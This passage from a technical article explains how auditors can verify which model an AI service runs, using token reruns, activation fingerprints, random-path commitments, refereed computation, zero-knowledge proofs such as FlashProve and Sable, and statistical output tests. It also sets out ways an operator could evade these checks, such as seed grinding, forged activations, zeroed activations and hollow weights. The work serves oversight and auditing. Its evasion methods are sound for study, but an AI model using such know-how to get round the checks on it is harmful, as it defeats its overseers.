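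In most honest runs, at least 98% of tokens matched when recomputed. The figure fell to 97% for Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, when A100 GPUs generated the text and H200s checked it, and to 95% with different serving software. However, 4-bit models matched on 92–93% of tokens. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% matched, because the next token is often nearly certain. An auditor therefore has to check many tokens to tell a fault from rounding differences.

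The results below are for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models. AUC is the chance that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column covers only the thresholds that matter most to an auditor, those with a false alarm rate below 1%.

| Fault | Tokens | AUC | AUC, under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
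| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 8-bit cache | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

The test detects 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens, roughly one long answer. The bank's more likely shortcut, running the model at 8 bits, takes a few thousand tokens to detect.

Mismatched hardware weakened the results for Qwen3-30B. When the researchers counted differences between A100 and H200 GPUs as normal, the average score missed both the wrong temperature and a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large scores revealed the bug within 10,000 tokens. With the same GPUs and software on both sides, the ordinary average detected these small faults within a few thousand tokens. For the two smaller models, mismatched hardware made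 almost no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues leave one honest setup out of their main results for Qwen3-30B. Its software caused differences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, so they decided not to treat these differences as harmless. A regulator would have to make a similar decision about the bank's software, preferably before the audit.

The need for many tokens also complicates the formula for $k$, which assumes that each check is enough to judge one answer. Combining short answers works well if the bank quantized the model for every request. But if the bank uses a 4-bit copy for only 1% of requests, the average score rises by about a hundredth as much, and normal variation between honest runs could easily hide the increase.

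### Ways around the seed

Karvonen and colleagues tried to disguise a quantized model by adjusting its temperature. This defeated a simpler test, which needs no seed and measures only how improbable the tokens are on average. The seeded test still detected the quantization.

If the bank chose the seeds, it could also cheat by trying hundreds of them, keeping the answer it liked best and reporting the seed that produced it. Every token would still match the declared model. Computing the seed from the log's sequence number would largely prevent this, provided the bank can't choose that number.

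At temperature zero, the auditor doesn't need a seed, because the declared model should always choose the token with the highest logit. Customers can already test providers of open models this way. The test is good for finding accidental faults, but a dishonest provider could pass the test by using the declared model only for requests at temperature zero.

The auditor also has to know exactly how the operator's software samples tokens. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test their method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model suggest several tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. They expect the method to work if the server records what happened to each suggestion. If the bank used speculative decoding, it would have a legitimate reason to run a small model on loan questions, and the regulator would need those records to confirm that the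 large model had approved the text.

### Activation fingerprints

When two models choose the same token, the token reveals nothing about the difference between them, but their activations usually still differ slightly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also tested fingerprints of the activations. For each token, the operator multiplies a list of several thousand activations $a$ by a random table of numbers $P$, which both sides generate from a shared seed. This produces a much shorter list, such as eight numbers. The auditor does the same with its own activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance

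$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

These random tables roughly preserve distances, so activations that differ a lot nearly always have fingerprints that differ a lot. For Qwen3-30B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 with under 1% false alarms. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens. With fingerprints, the regulator could therefore judge each loan answer separately, and the formula for $k$ would apply again.

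The operator has to change its software and store extra data. On matched GPUs, less than half a byte per token was enough to detect the 8-bit cache almost perfectly. For Qwen3-30B on mismatched GPUs, reaching an AUC of 0.999 took 7.25 bytes per token.

TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprint published by Ong and colleagues in 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into a polynomial to save space. For the mismatched GPUs, it needed 32 bytes per token to reach the same AUC. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed a competing method, also report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

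SVIP, from Sun and colleagues (2025), doesn't require the user to rerun the model. For each model, it trains an additional task whose correct result depends on a secret. Anchuri and colleagues object that users have to trust an intermediary to hand out these secrets. The provider can also pose as a user and try to work out the secret, so the intermediary has to keep replacing it.

A more basic weakness of an activation fingerprint is that it shows that a text and a set of activations fit the declared model, but not that the model wrote the text. If a bank employee writes "You should take our premium loan" and runs the declared model over this sentence once, the model produces genuine activations, as it would for any text, and the fingerprint passes. The seeded token test would probably catch this, because the declared model would have chosen other words.

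Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints still remove the financial motive for cheating, since a cheat has to run the declared model anyway. This is only partly convincing, because they estimate that reading a finished text is three to five times as fast as writing one. A bank could therefore save money by writing with the small model and using the large one only to produce the fingerprints. They recommend combining both tests for the most important uses.

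### Opening a random path

All of these reruns require a machine that can run the full model. Anchuri and colleagues designed a check that an ordinary computer can do in milliseconds. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, only a commitment to them, which the operator publishes before the audit. For each request:

1. The operator runs the model, commits to every activation in a Merkle tree, and sends the commitment with the answer.
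2. The auditor replies with a random number, which determines a path through the network. The path starts at a random output and goes back one layer at a time, each time to a random activation that feeds into the current one.
3. For each activation on the path, the operator reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The auditor checks these against the two commitments and recomputes each activation on the path from the values that feed into it.

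Suppose the bank declared Model A from the earlier example but ran Model B. Model B's activations were 1.5 and 2, and its output was −0.5. Applying Model A's weights to those activations gives $1 \cdot 1.5 - 0.5 \cdot 2 = 0.5$, so the first check fails.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking one activation chosen at random from the whole network. This doesn't work well, because related models differ mainly in their later layers, and a check in an early layer usually passes even when the answer is wrong. A path always includes the late layers and leads back to the input, which the operator can't change because the applicant wrote it.

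Rounding causes less trouble in a sampled check than in a full rerun. Each check starts from values the operator has committed to, so small differences can't build up from layer to layer. The auditor still has to allow a small tolerance.

### Trace separation and its tests

The protocol depends on an assumption called trace separation: if two models give sufficiently different outputs for the same input, their activations also differ by at least a certain amount, except with a small probability $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. If a test misses such a difference with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$, a substitute model escapes detection with probability at most

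$$\varepsilon \leq \varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{test}}$$

This holds only if the operator runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's activations. Nobody has proved that real networks have trace separation, so the evidence for the protocol's security is experimental.

One experiment used two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The researchers trained one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They then gave both copies 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each. The activations were almost the same in the first layers and differed more in later ones. Averaged over a path, the difference was never below 0.070.

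Another experiment compared the base version of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with the version its developer had trained further for chat. Their weights differed by only about 5%. On 25 short texts, the average difference in their activations grew from 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks of layers to 0.267 in the last.

These experiments support trace separation, but they test the protocol only indirectly. The researchers measured how far the substitute's activations differed from the declared model's. In the protocol, the auditor doesn't know the declared model's activations and can only check whether the operator's values are consistent with each other. The experiments also didn't include a quantized copy of the declared model, which is probably what a bank would use to save money. Anchuri and colleagues list quantized models as future work because a cheat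 could exploit their rounding errors.

They also tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B. In one attack, they used an optimization program to search for an input that would lead the declared model to the false output. Across about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations differed from the true ones by at least 0.37. In a more aggressive attack, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to fit, which reduced the smallest difference to 0.031.

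The choice of tolerance also matters. On a tiny network that classifies flowers, 73% of attempts to work backwards from the output produced activations within 0.1 of the true ones in every layer. With a tolerance of 0.0001, no attempts passed.

A forger can lower the chance of being caught by changing fewer values. Suppose the bank wants Model A's output to be −0.5 instead of 1.5. It can leave the second activation at its true value of 1 and change the first from 2 to 0. The activations then match the forged output, because $1 \cdot 0 - 0.5 \cdot 1 = -0.5$. Only the first activation is wrong, and a random path misses it half the time.

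In a layer with $N$ activations, a single path has a $1/N$ chance of finding a single false value. For a layer of 4,096 activations, as in Llama-2-7B, the detection formula shows that a 95% chance of finding it requires about 12,300 paths. Anchuri and colleagues suggest opening several paths or concentrating on the layers most sensitive to tampering. Neither approach yet gives a guarantee against an operator who can forge anything.

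### What the path test costs

Anchuri and colleagues measured the costs for Llama-2-7B on a consumer GPU and compared them with zkLLM, a system that produces a zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's time | 5.8 ms to commit | 388.3 s to prove |
| Auditor's time | 12.4 ms | 2.36 s |
| Size of the proof | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

The path test is about 67,000 times faster for the operator, so the bank could commit to every answer and let the regulator choose which to check, but the regulator gets a much weaker guarantee. The 12,300 separate proofs used against a forger who changes a single activation would total about 42 gigabytes.

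The operator also has to be able to open the commitment later. The 5.8 milliseconds cover 192 tables of 64 by 4,096 activations, which take about 100 megabytes at 16 bits. The bank would have to store this for every request until the regulator had chosen its sample, or compute it again when asked. Recomputing works only if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, because one different bit would change the digests. The regulator can't collect proofs in advance, because the random number has to arrive after the bank commits. A secure version without this exchange is still an open problem.

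### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two servers that run the same committed model and disagree about the answer. A referee can find out which one is right without running the model, as long as at least one server is honest. This is called refereed computation, and some blockchain systems already settle disputes this way.

Each server commits to a list of all its activations in order, with a hash of everything before each entry. The referee first compares the entries in the middle. If they match, the hashes show that everything before them also matches, so the disagreement starts later. Otherwise, it starts there or earlier. The referee keeps halving the list until it finds the first activation that differs, then computes that one from inputs both servers accept. For the roughly 50 million activations in the Llama-2-7B test, this takes about 26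 rounds.

In the forged example for Model A, an honest server would report 2 for the first activation and the bank would report 0. The referee would calculate $\phi(0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1) = 2$ and reject the bank's answer. Unlike the random path, this method always finds the false value, and its guarantee doesn't depend on trace separation.

This method requires both servers to get exactly the same numbers. If two honest servers rounded differently, the referee could reject a correct answer. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes by rerunning requests and has the same requirement. It warns that a difference of a single bit would make honest disagreement look like cheating.

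The regulator would also have to find a second party with the weights and enough computing power. That party could rerun a random sample instead of every request, so the formula for $k$ applies again. Running 299 checks would take little computation even for a very large model.

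## Zero-knowledge proofs that committed weights produced an answer

The bank can send a zero-knowledge proof with its answer, and the regulator can check the proof on an ordinary computer against a commitment to the weights that the bank published earlier. Rerunning the request would require a machine that can run the whole model, and usually a copy of the weights, but checking the proof requires neither. Nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer or find a second party with the same model. The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof, which fell sharply in 2026 but is still too much for everyday use.

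### Turning a forward pass into equations

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in these proofs: commitments, a protocol for checking long sums, and table lookups. First, in March, the bank commits to every weight of its large model. This kind of commitment lets the bank later prove the value of a single weight or of a weighted sum of the weights.

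Next, the bank writes the forward pass as a set of equations in a finite field. The field here is the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by $p$. If $p$ is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9, and −4 is the same as 97. Proof systems use fields because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so comparing them at one random point almost always reveals a difference.

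Fractions have to become whole numbers, usually by scaling. The first-layer weights of Model A from the earlier example were 0.5, 1, 1 and −1, and doubling them gives 1, 2, 2 and −2. The model then scales its results back down and rounds them, and the equations have to describe these steps too. To divide 47 by 10 and drop the remainder, the bank supplies 4 and 7 and proves that 47 = 10 · 4 + 7 and that 7 lies between 0 and 9.

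When $p$ is 101, 5 and 106 are the same number in the field, so a bank could pass one off as the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, small enough for fast arithmetic on a GPU. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach about 540 million, which leaves little room below $p$. Solberg therefore derives limits for every step that keep both sides of each equation below $p$.

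### Checking a matrix product by sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Here are Model A's doubled weights, multiplied by the inputs of two applicants. The first applicant has inputs 2 and 1, as before, and the second has 1 and 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&7\\2&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

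Checking all four entries would require the regulator to redo the multiplication with the secret weights. Instead, it picks two random numbers, say $r = 2$ and $s = 3$, and checks one random combination of the entries. It multiplies the first row of the result by $1-r = -1$ and the second by $r = 2$, then adds them to get (0, −15). It combines these two numbers the same way, using $1-s = -2$ and $s = 3$, to get −45.

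The same mixture of the rows of weights is (3, −6), and the same mixture of the columns of inputs is (−1, 7). If the multiplication is correct, then

$$3\cdot(-1) + (-6)\cdot 7 = -45$$

This sum has only two terms, but in a real model it would have thousands, and the regulator doesn't know the numbers in it. The sumcheck protocol reduces it to a single product:

1. The bank draws a straight line through the two weight values, $3-9z$, which is 3 at $z=0$ and −6 at $z=1$. It does the same for the input values, which gives $-1+8z$. It sends the regulator the product of the two lines, $g(z) = -3+33z-72z^2$.
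2. The regulator checks that $g(0)+g(1) = -3-42 = -45$.
3. The regulator picks another random number, say $z = 4$. The bank shows that the two lines have the values −33 and 31 there. The regulator checks that their product, −1,023, equals $g(4)$.

These are ordinary integers for readability. In the field with $p = 101$, −45 would be 56 and −1,023 would be 88.

The −33 is a weighted sum of the four weights, so the bank can prove it from the commitment. The 31 is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so the 31 becomes the value to check there, just as the −45 came from checking the next layer. The checks run backwards through the network until they reach the request, which the regulator can read.

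Suppose the bank claims that the top-left entry is 5 instead of 4. The mixture becomes −43, so the bank has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −43, which can't be the true $g$. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so with 101 possible values of $z$, the check in step 3 catches the bank at least 99 times out of 101. The bank could also get lucky earlier, because the false entry drops out of the mixture if $r$ or $s$ is 1. Real systems make both kinds of luck negligible by drawing the random numbers from a far larger set, and Solberg's has about $2^{124}$ elements.

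Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The protocol suits neural networks well. The regularity that made a dense network's execution records uninformative also makes the network easy to describe in equations, and these equations involve every weight.

### Looking up the other steps

Some steps aren't sums of products. These include $\phi$, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the exponentials that language models use. For each of these, the proof system has a table of every allowed input with its correct output. The table for $\phi$ includes the pairs (−4, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (7, 7). The bank has to show that every pair it used is in the table. If it claimed that $\phi(-4) = 4$, it would fail, because (−4, 4) isn't in the table.

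A lookup argument checks all the pairs together. In a common version called LogUp, the bank packs each pair into a single number and states how often it used each row of the table. The regulator picks a random $\alpha$ and checks that

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha - v_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\alpha - t_j}$$

where $v_i$ are the pairs the bank used, $t_j$ are the rows of the table, and $m_j$ is how often the bank says it used row $j$. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match.

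This test can be fooled in a finite field because the counts are also reduced modulo $p$. If the bank used the same false pair exactly $p$ times, its terms would add up to $p/(\alpha - v)$, which is zero, and the test would miss it. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, far more than the 2.1 billion needed to do this. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion and checks each group separately.

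For a mixture of experts, the equations also have to show that the expert router chose the experts with the highest scores, which a log of expert choices cannot show. In one of Solberg's tests, the verifier rejected a proof in which a token went to an expert that the router had not selected.

### Binding the proof to a request

In the steps so far, the regulator sends random numbers and the bank replies. To avoid this exchange, the bank computes the numbers itself by hashing the commitment, the request, the answer and the earlier parts of the proof. This is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. If the bank changes any of these inputs to suit a number it has seen, the number changes too. A proof made for one request also fails for any other, because the hashes no longer match.

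Anyone can check the finished proof at any time without contacting the bank. A short proof of this kind that is also zero-knowledge is called a zkSNARK. The bank makes the proof zero-knowledge by adding random numbers that hide the values it reveals along the way.

### What an accepted proof shows

Solberg writes the goal as

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $x$ is the request, $r$ is a random seed that the operator didn't choose, and $W$ is the set of weights behind the public commitment. $F$ is the exact rule for computing the answer, including the arrangement of the layers, the number formats and every rounding step. If the regulator accepts the proof, then apart from a negligible chance of error, the bank knows weights that match the commitment and give exactly this answer. For Sable, Solberg calculates an error of about $2^{-103}$, assuming that the hash function behaves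 like a random one.

Such a proof would settle the bank's claims about its large model and the model's precision, because a model converted to 8 bits is a different $F$ with different weights. The filter is also a model, so the bank could prove the filter's verdict the same way. The regulator would still need evidence that the bank never sends applicants a draft that the filter rejected.

The system prompt is part of $x$. A regulator with a copy of the March version could include it in the check, but an applicant has never seen it. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), existing systems that prove the entire computation don't handle hidden prompts.

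A proof also doesn't show whether the committed weights are any good. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, published in 2026 by Gong, Liu and Li, which exploits proofs that reveal a model's architecture but hide its weights. A provider commits to a model that looks very large but has zeros or simple patterns in place of most of its weights, so it takes little compute to run and every proof is still valid.

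The remedy is to connect the commitment to a test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated score on a public set of questions. If the bank's large model had such a proof and every loan answer referred to the same commitment, the regulator would know that the tested model had produced those answers. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, and that this appears feasible with current methods.

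### What it costs to produce a proof

zkLLM, published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, showed that such proofs were possible for models with billions of parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, it needed 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters.

Proving a whole answer this way, one pass at a time, would mean proving the earlier text again with each pass. A more recent system, DeepProve, proves the whole generated sequence at once. Xia and colleagues list its top speed as 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 86 tokens a minute for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. DeepProve ran on ordinary processors, but the bank's large model is hundreds of times bigger than either model tested.

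Xia and colleagues explain why proving a computation takes so much more work than running it. GPUs have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proof systems have mostly left these unused because field elements are longer. The prover must also account for every activation and lookup, then encode and hash all of this data or process it in some other computationally intensive way. One proof system allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The step fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system handled one layer at a time.

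Measurements published in November 2026 cover six proof systems, and no single source of overhead dominates in every case. In fine-tuning, the overhead of opening the commitment to the fixed weights barely changed between inputs of 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the overhead of handling the activations grew. If the same holds for answering questions, a proof has more overhead per token for a short answer than for a long one.

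Sable proved the computation of 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, though it ran on a newer GPU. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own serving software.

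The proof is 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable leaves out the zero-knowledge part, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are public. A customer of a company that hosts open models could use it, but the bank couldn't if it wanted to keep its weights secret.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduces FlashProve, a zkSNARK system that works for a much larger model. Anthropic developed it with cryptographers from institutions including EPFL and MIT. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic's model Claude produced the improvements behind the system by finding new ways to apply known cryptographic tools.

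The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture of experts from Meta with 400 billion parameters, in a 4-bit version released by a third party. Each token uses only about 16 billion of the parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

| | FlashProve with Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
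| Commitment that each customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Speed of proving on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking the proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Memory needed besides the GPU's | About 290 GB |

At this speed, a 1,024-token request takes just over nine seconds of GPU time. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, making it more than 5,000 times slower. It also mentions Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens a second for a different model but has not published its code.

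FlashProve still requires a lot of computing time. Anthropic compared it with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running the same model at 8 bits on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across all runs and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with processing prompts. Models process text faster than they generate it, so the slowdown relative to generating an answer should be somewhat smaller.

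Proving every answer would be too expensive for any bank, but a sample would be enough. Suppose the assistant answers a million questions a month and the regulator asks for proofs of 299 random answers, the sample size from the earlier example. Since each proof takes 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary request, the 299 proofs would take as much as about 28,000 ordinary requests and add less than 3% to the total.

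FlashProve's limits are a bigger problem than its price. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the question and the system prompt, and a system prompt alone can be longer than that. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, hides the weights but not the architecture, and requires the model to choose tokens without randomness. According to Solberg, it also accepts as valid an answer that the operator cut short, whereas Sable checks that the model itself stopped there.

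By default, a proof checks only the token that follows the text in the window. If the bank wrote an answer with the small model and used the large model only for the last token, the proof would pass. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of the answer, and Ticong reports that it did not measurably affect speed. An auditor should therefore require this setting, although it applies a looser rule to each token.

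### What the team proved in Lean

A dishonest operator could exploit a mistake in a proof system, so the FlashProve team proved three properties of the protocol in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Completeness means that an honest operator's proof passes, soundness means that a false statement fails except with negligible probability, and zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights. Song notes that the zero-knowledge result covers single requests but does not yet cover proving requests together in a batch, the method FlashProve used to reach its top speed.

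The team also wrote a program in Lean for checking FlashProve's proofs and showed that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This program is slow, so the 17-second figure comes from a second checking program, written in C++. Both programs gave the same result on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. Help Net Security adds that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three versions of the system, and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

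The software that produces proofs has no formal guarantee. This matters less to the regulator, because an error in the software normally makes the proof fail. It could matter to the bank, because a faulty program might leak information about the weights.

### The integer model and the model in service

All of these systems prove integer calculations, but commercial services run their models in floating point. Floating-point results vary between honest runs, so they don't follow a single exact rule $F$ that a proof could cover. Systems like FlashProve and Sable replace the model with an integer version that behaves similarly but not identically.

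Ticong reports that Anthropic's team compared 192 replies written by ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's choices, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest operator that served the usual model and then tried to prove exact agreement would have failed for all 192. The team only scored these replies and didn't run the full proofs.

This is not very surprising, because even rare disagreements add up over a long reply. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model had different top-ranked next tokens at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of encyclopaedia text. At the lower rate, only about one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Models usually write more predictable text than an encyclopaedia, but even if they disagreed at only 1% of positions, 95% of 300-token replies would contain a mismatch.

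FlashProve's looser rule accepts some tokens that aren't the integer model's top choice. This lets honest replies pass, but it also accepts more of a substitute model's tokens. Where both of the bank's models give reasonable probability to "15" and "20", the small model could output either. The regulator would have to measure how often a small or quantized model passes under this rule, much as Karvonen and colleagues did for their token scores.

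The bank could also avoid the problem by deploying the integer model. Solberg wrote software for this and tested it on Qwen2.5-32B. Handling one request at a time, it generated 27.5 tokens a second, slightly more than standard software running the model in 8-bit floating point. With 32 requests at once, it reached 79% of that software's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

The integer model was slightly less accurate than the original:

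| Qwen2.5-32B | Same next token as the 16-bit model | Exam questions (MMLU) | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

On two Qwen3 models, the integer versions lost up to 1.6 percentage points on the exam questions and 1.7 on the maths problems. Solberg traced about a third of the gap in text prediction for Qwen2.5-32B to one step that rounds to 8 bits. Using 12 bits there would close that part of the gap but make proofs an estimated 30% to 68% slower, depending on text length.

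A bank could probably accept losses of this size. It would then have to declare the integer version as its model and repeat the March tests on it, because the earlier results are for a model it no longer uses. A company that serves millions of people with carefully tuned floating-point software would find switching much harder to justify.

### Proving random pieces of the real computation

Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026 as a response to FlashProve. It leaves the floating-point service unchanged. While the model answers, the software records and commits to the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. A separate program later proves that a random sample of these blocks is correct within rounding limits.

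The check resembles the random paths of Anchuri and colleagues, except that the numbers stay secret. Suppose the server recorded inputs of 2 and 1 to the last layer of Model A, and an output of 1.498. The exact calculation inside the proof gives $1\cdot 2 - 0.5\cdot 1 = 1.5$, a difference of 0.002. If rounding could account for a difference of up to 0.01, the block passes. As with the random paths, rounding errors can't build up from layer to layer.

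The bank also commits to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens, so a proof would cover the system prompt without showing it to the applicant.

The bank picks the sample by hashing its own commitments, so it can try again if it doesn't like the result. It could add a different random number to the commitment, see which blocks the hash selects, and repeat this until the sample misses the bad ones. Song allows for $2^{64}$ such attempts. If at least half of the computation is bad, measured by its cost, one sample misses it with probability at most ½, and 105 samples all miss it with probability at most $2^{-105}$. The chance that any of the attempts succeeds is then at most

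$$2^{64}\times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

or about one in two trillion. Five samples would give a 97% chance of detection if the regulator picked them after the bank had committed. The other hundred make up for the bank's freedom to retry. Song also offers a version in which an outside party supplies the random seed. This needs 51 samples and allows for $2^{30}$ attempts, which leaves a chance of $2^{-21}$.

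The full system draws separate samples from three pools of computation blocks and generation steps, so the total is 315. A lower threshold makes it stricter and more expensive:

| Share of bad work that the proof must detect | Samples per pool | Cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 6.6 |

Song's guarantee does not apply below the threshold, so at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, without violating it. Song argues that common ways of saving money far exceed the threshold. Using a cheaper model makes practically every block wrong. Quantizing all the matrix multiplications put 68% of the computation outside the rounding limits, and 100% once the system also counted errors against nearby connected blocks.

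This is reasonable if the only worry is a provider that cuts costs, but for the loan assistant it leaves out the most harmful kind of change. Replacing "20,000" with "50,000" in an otherwise genuine answer would change one or two tokens out of perhaps a hundred. Song explicitly excludes such tampering from what the system protects against.

Song also excludes some cheats designed to exploit the checks. In one, a provider sets the activations for the earlier text to zero after the sixth of 80 layers. The later layers are then perfectly consistent with each other, because they process the zeros correctly. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading the text, while the system counts only about 4% of the computation as bad. Nobody has measured how much this would degrade the answers. If they stayed usable, the cheat would be a serious hole in the guarantee against cost-cutting,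 and calling it "exotic", as Song does, would not justify excluding it.

### Tests of FlashProve-Next

In tests on five models with up to 30 billion parameters, the rounding limits caused no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications and expert computations or 1.96 million rows from other steps. But when a single token went to the wrong expert, the system detected the error only 11.5% of the time for Qwen3-30B and 38% for gpt-oss-20b, another mixture-of-experts model. Song explains that some experts had tied scores, so the system had to accept either choice.

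The largest model for which Song proved a full reply with the intended number of samples has only 0.6 billion parameters. In the version with an outside seed, the proof took 570 seconds, 450 of them on the GPU, and checking it took 11 seconds. A version with fewer samples rejected all 14 attempts to cheat with altered weights. For a model with 4 billion parameters, Song used only six samples instead of 153, which showed that the software could handle the size but gave almost no security. The test on Qwen3-30B covered one component, revealed the weights it used, and didn't connect the computation to the answer that the server sent.

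Some of the theory is also unfinished. Song checked large parts of the protocol in Lean, but not the link between the protocol and the software that builds the equations. The newest version of the protocol, which produced the results for the two small models, still lacks a complete proof that it is zero-knowledge. The rounding limits come from measurements, so each new type of chip needs its own tests.

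Even with sampling, proving an answer from the 0.6-billion-parameter model still took about 103 times as long as generating it. Recording the computation also slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1% for one short request and by 13% for eight long ones. To keep the cost of proofs below the cost of serving, Song proposes that providers commit to every answer but prove no more than 1% of them.

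## Statistical tests on the outputs alone

Nearly every check described so far depends on the operator's cooperation, because the auditor needs a log, a hardware report, a random seed or a proof. An auditor with none of these can still send questions to the service and read the answers. The answers are sampled, so one proves very little, but a few hundred show how often the service produces each wording. The auditor can compare these frequencies with those from a trusted copy of the declared model.

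### A two-sample test

Suppose the regulator has a trusted copy of the bank's large model and sends the same question ten times to the copy and ten times to the bank. For simplicity, it looks only at the first word, which is always "You" or "Based":

| | "You" | "Based" |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 8 | 2 |
| Bank | 2 | 8 |

If both ran the same model with the same settings, only chance would decide which of the 20 answers came from the bank. The regulator therefore considers every way of dividing the 20 answers into two piles of ten. The piles differ at least as much as the real ones in 4,252 of the 184,756 divisions, or 2.3%, which is called the p-value. A regulator who flags the bank whenever the p-value is below 5% will falsely accuse an honest bank at most 5% of the time. If the counts were seven and three instead of eight and two, the p-value would be 17.9% and the bank would pass.

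False alarms add up, as they do with repeated reruns. With monthly tests, the chance of flagging an honest bank at least once in a year is up to 46%. The test's power, which is the chance that it flags a service that does run something else, also matters.

Whole answers differ in more than their first word. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. In simplified form, they then compute

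$$D = \bar k_{\text{copy}} + \bar k_{\text{service}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{mixed}}$$

where each $\bar k$ is the average count over pairs of answers: two from the copy, two from the service, or one from each. In the example, 29 of the 45 pairs from the copy have the same first word, as do 29 of the 45 pairs from the bank, but only 32 of the 100 mixed pairs. This gives $D = 0.644 + 0.644 - 0.64 \approx 0.65$. For two identical models, $D$ averages zero. The regulator gets a p-value by shuffling the answers as before.

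### The first survey of commercial services

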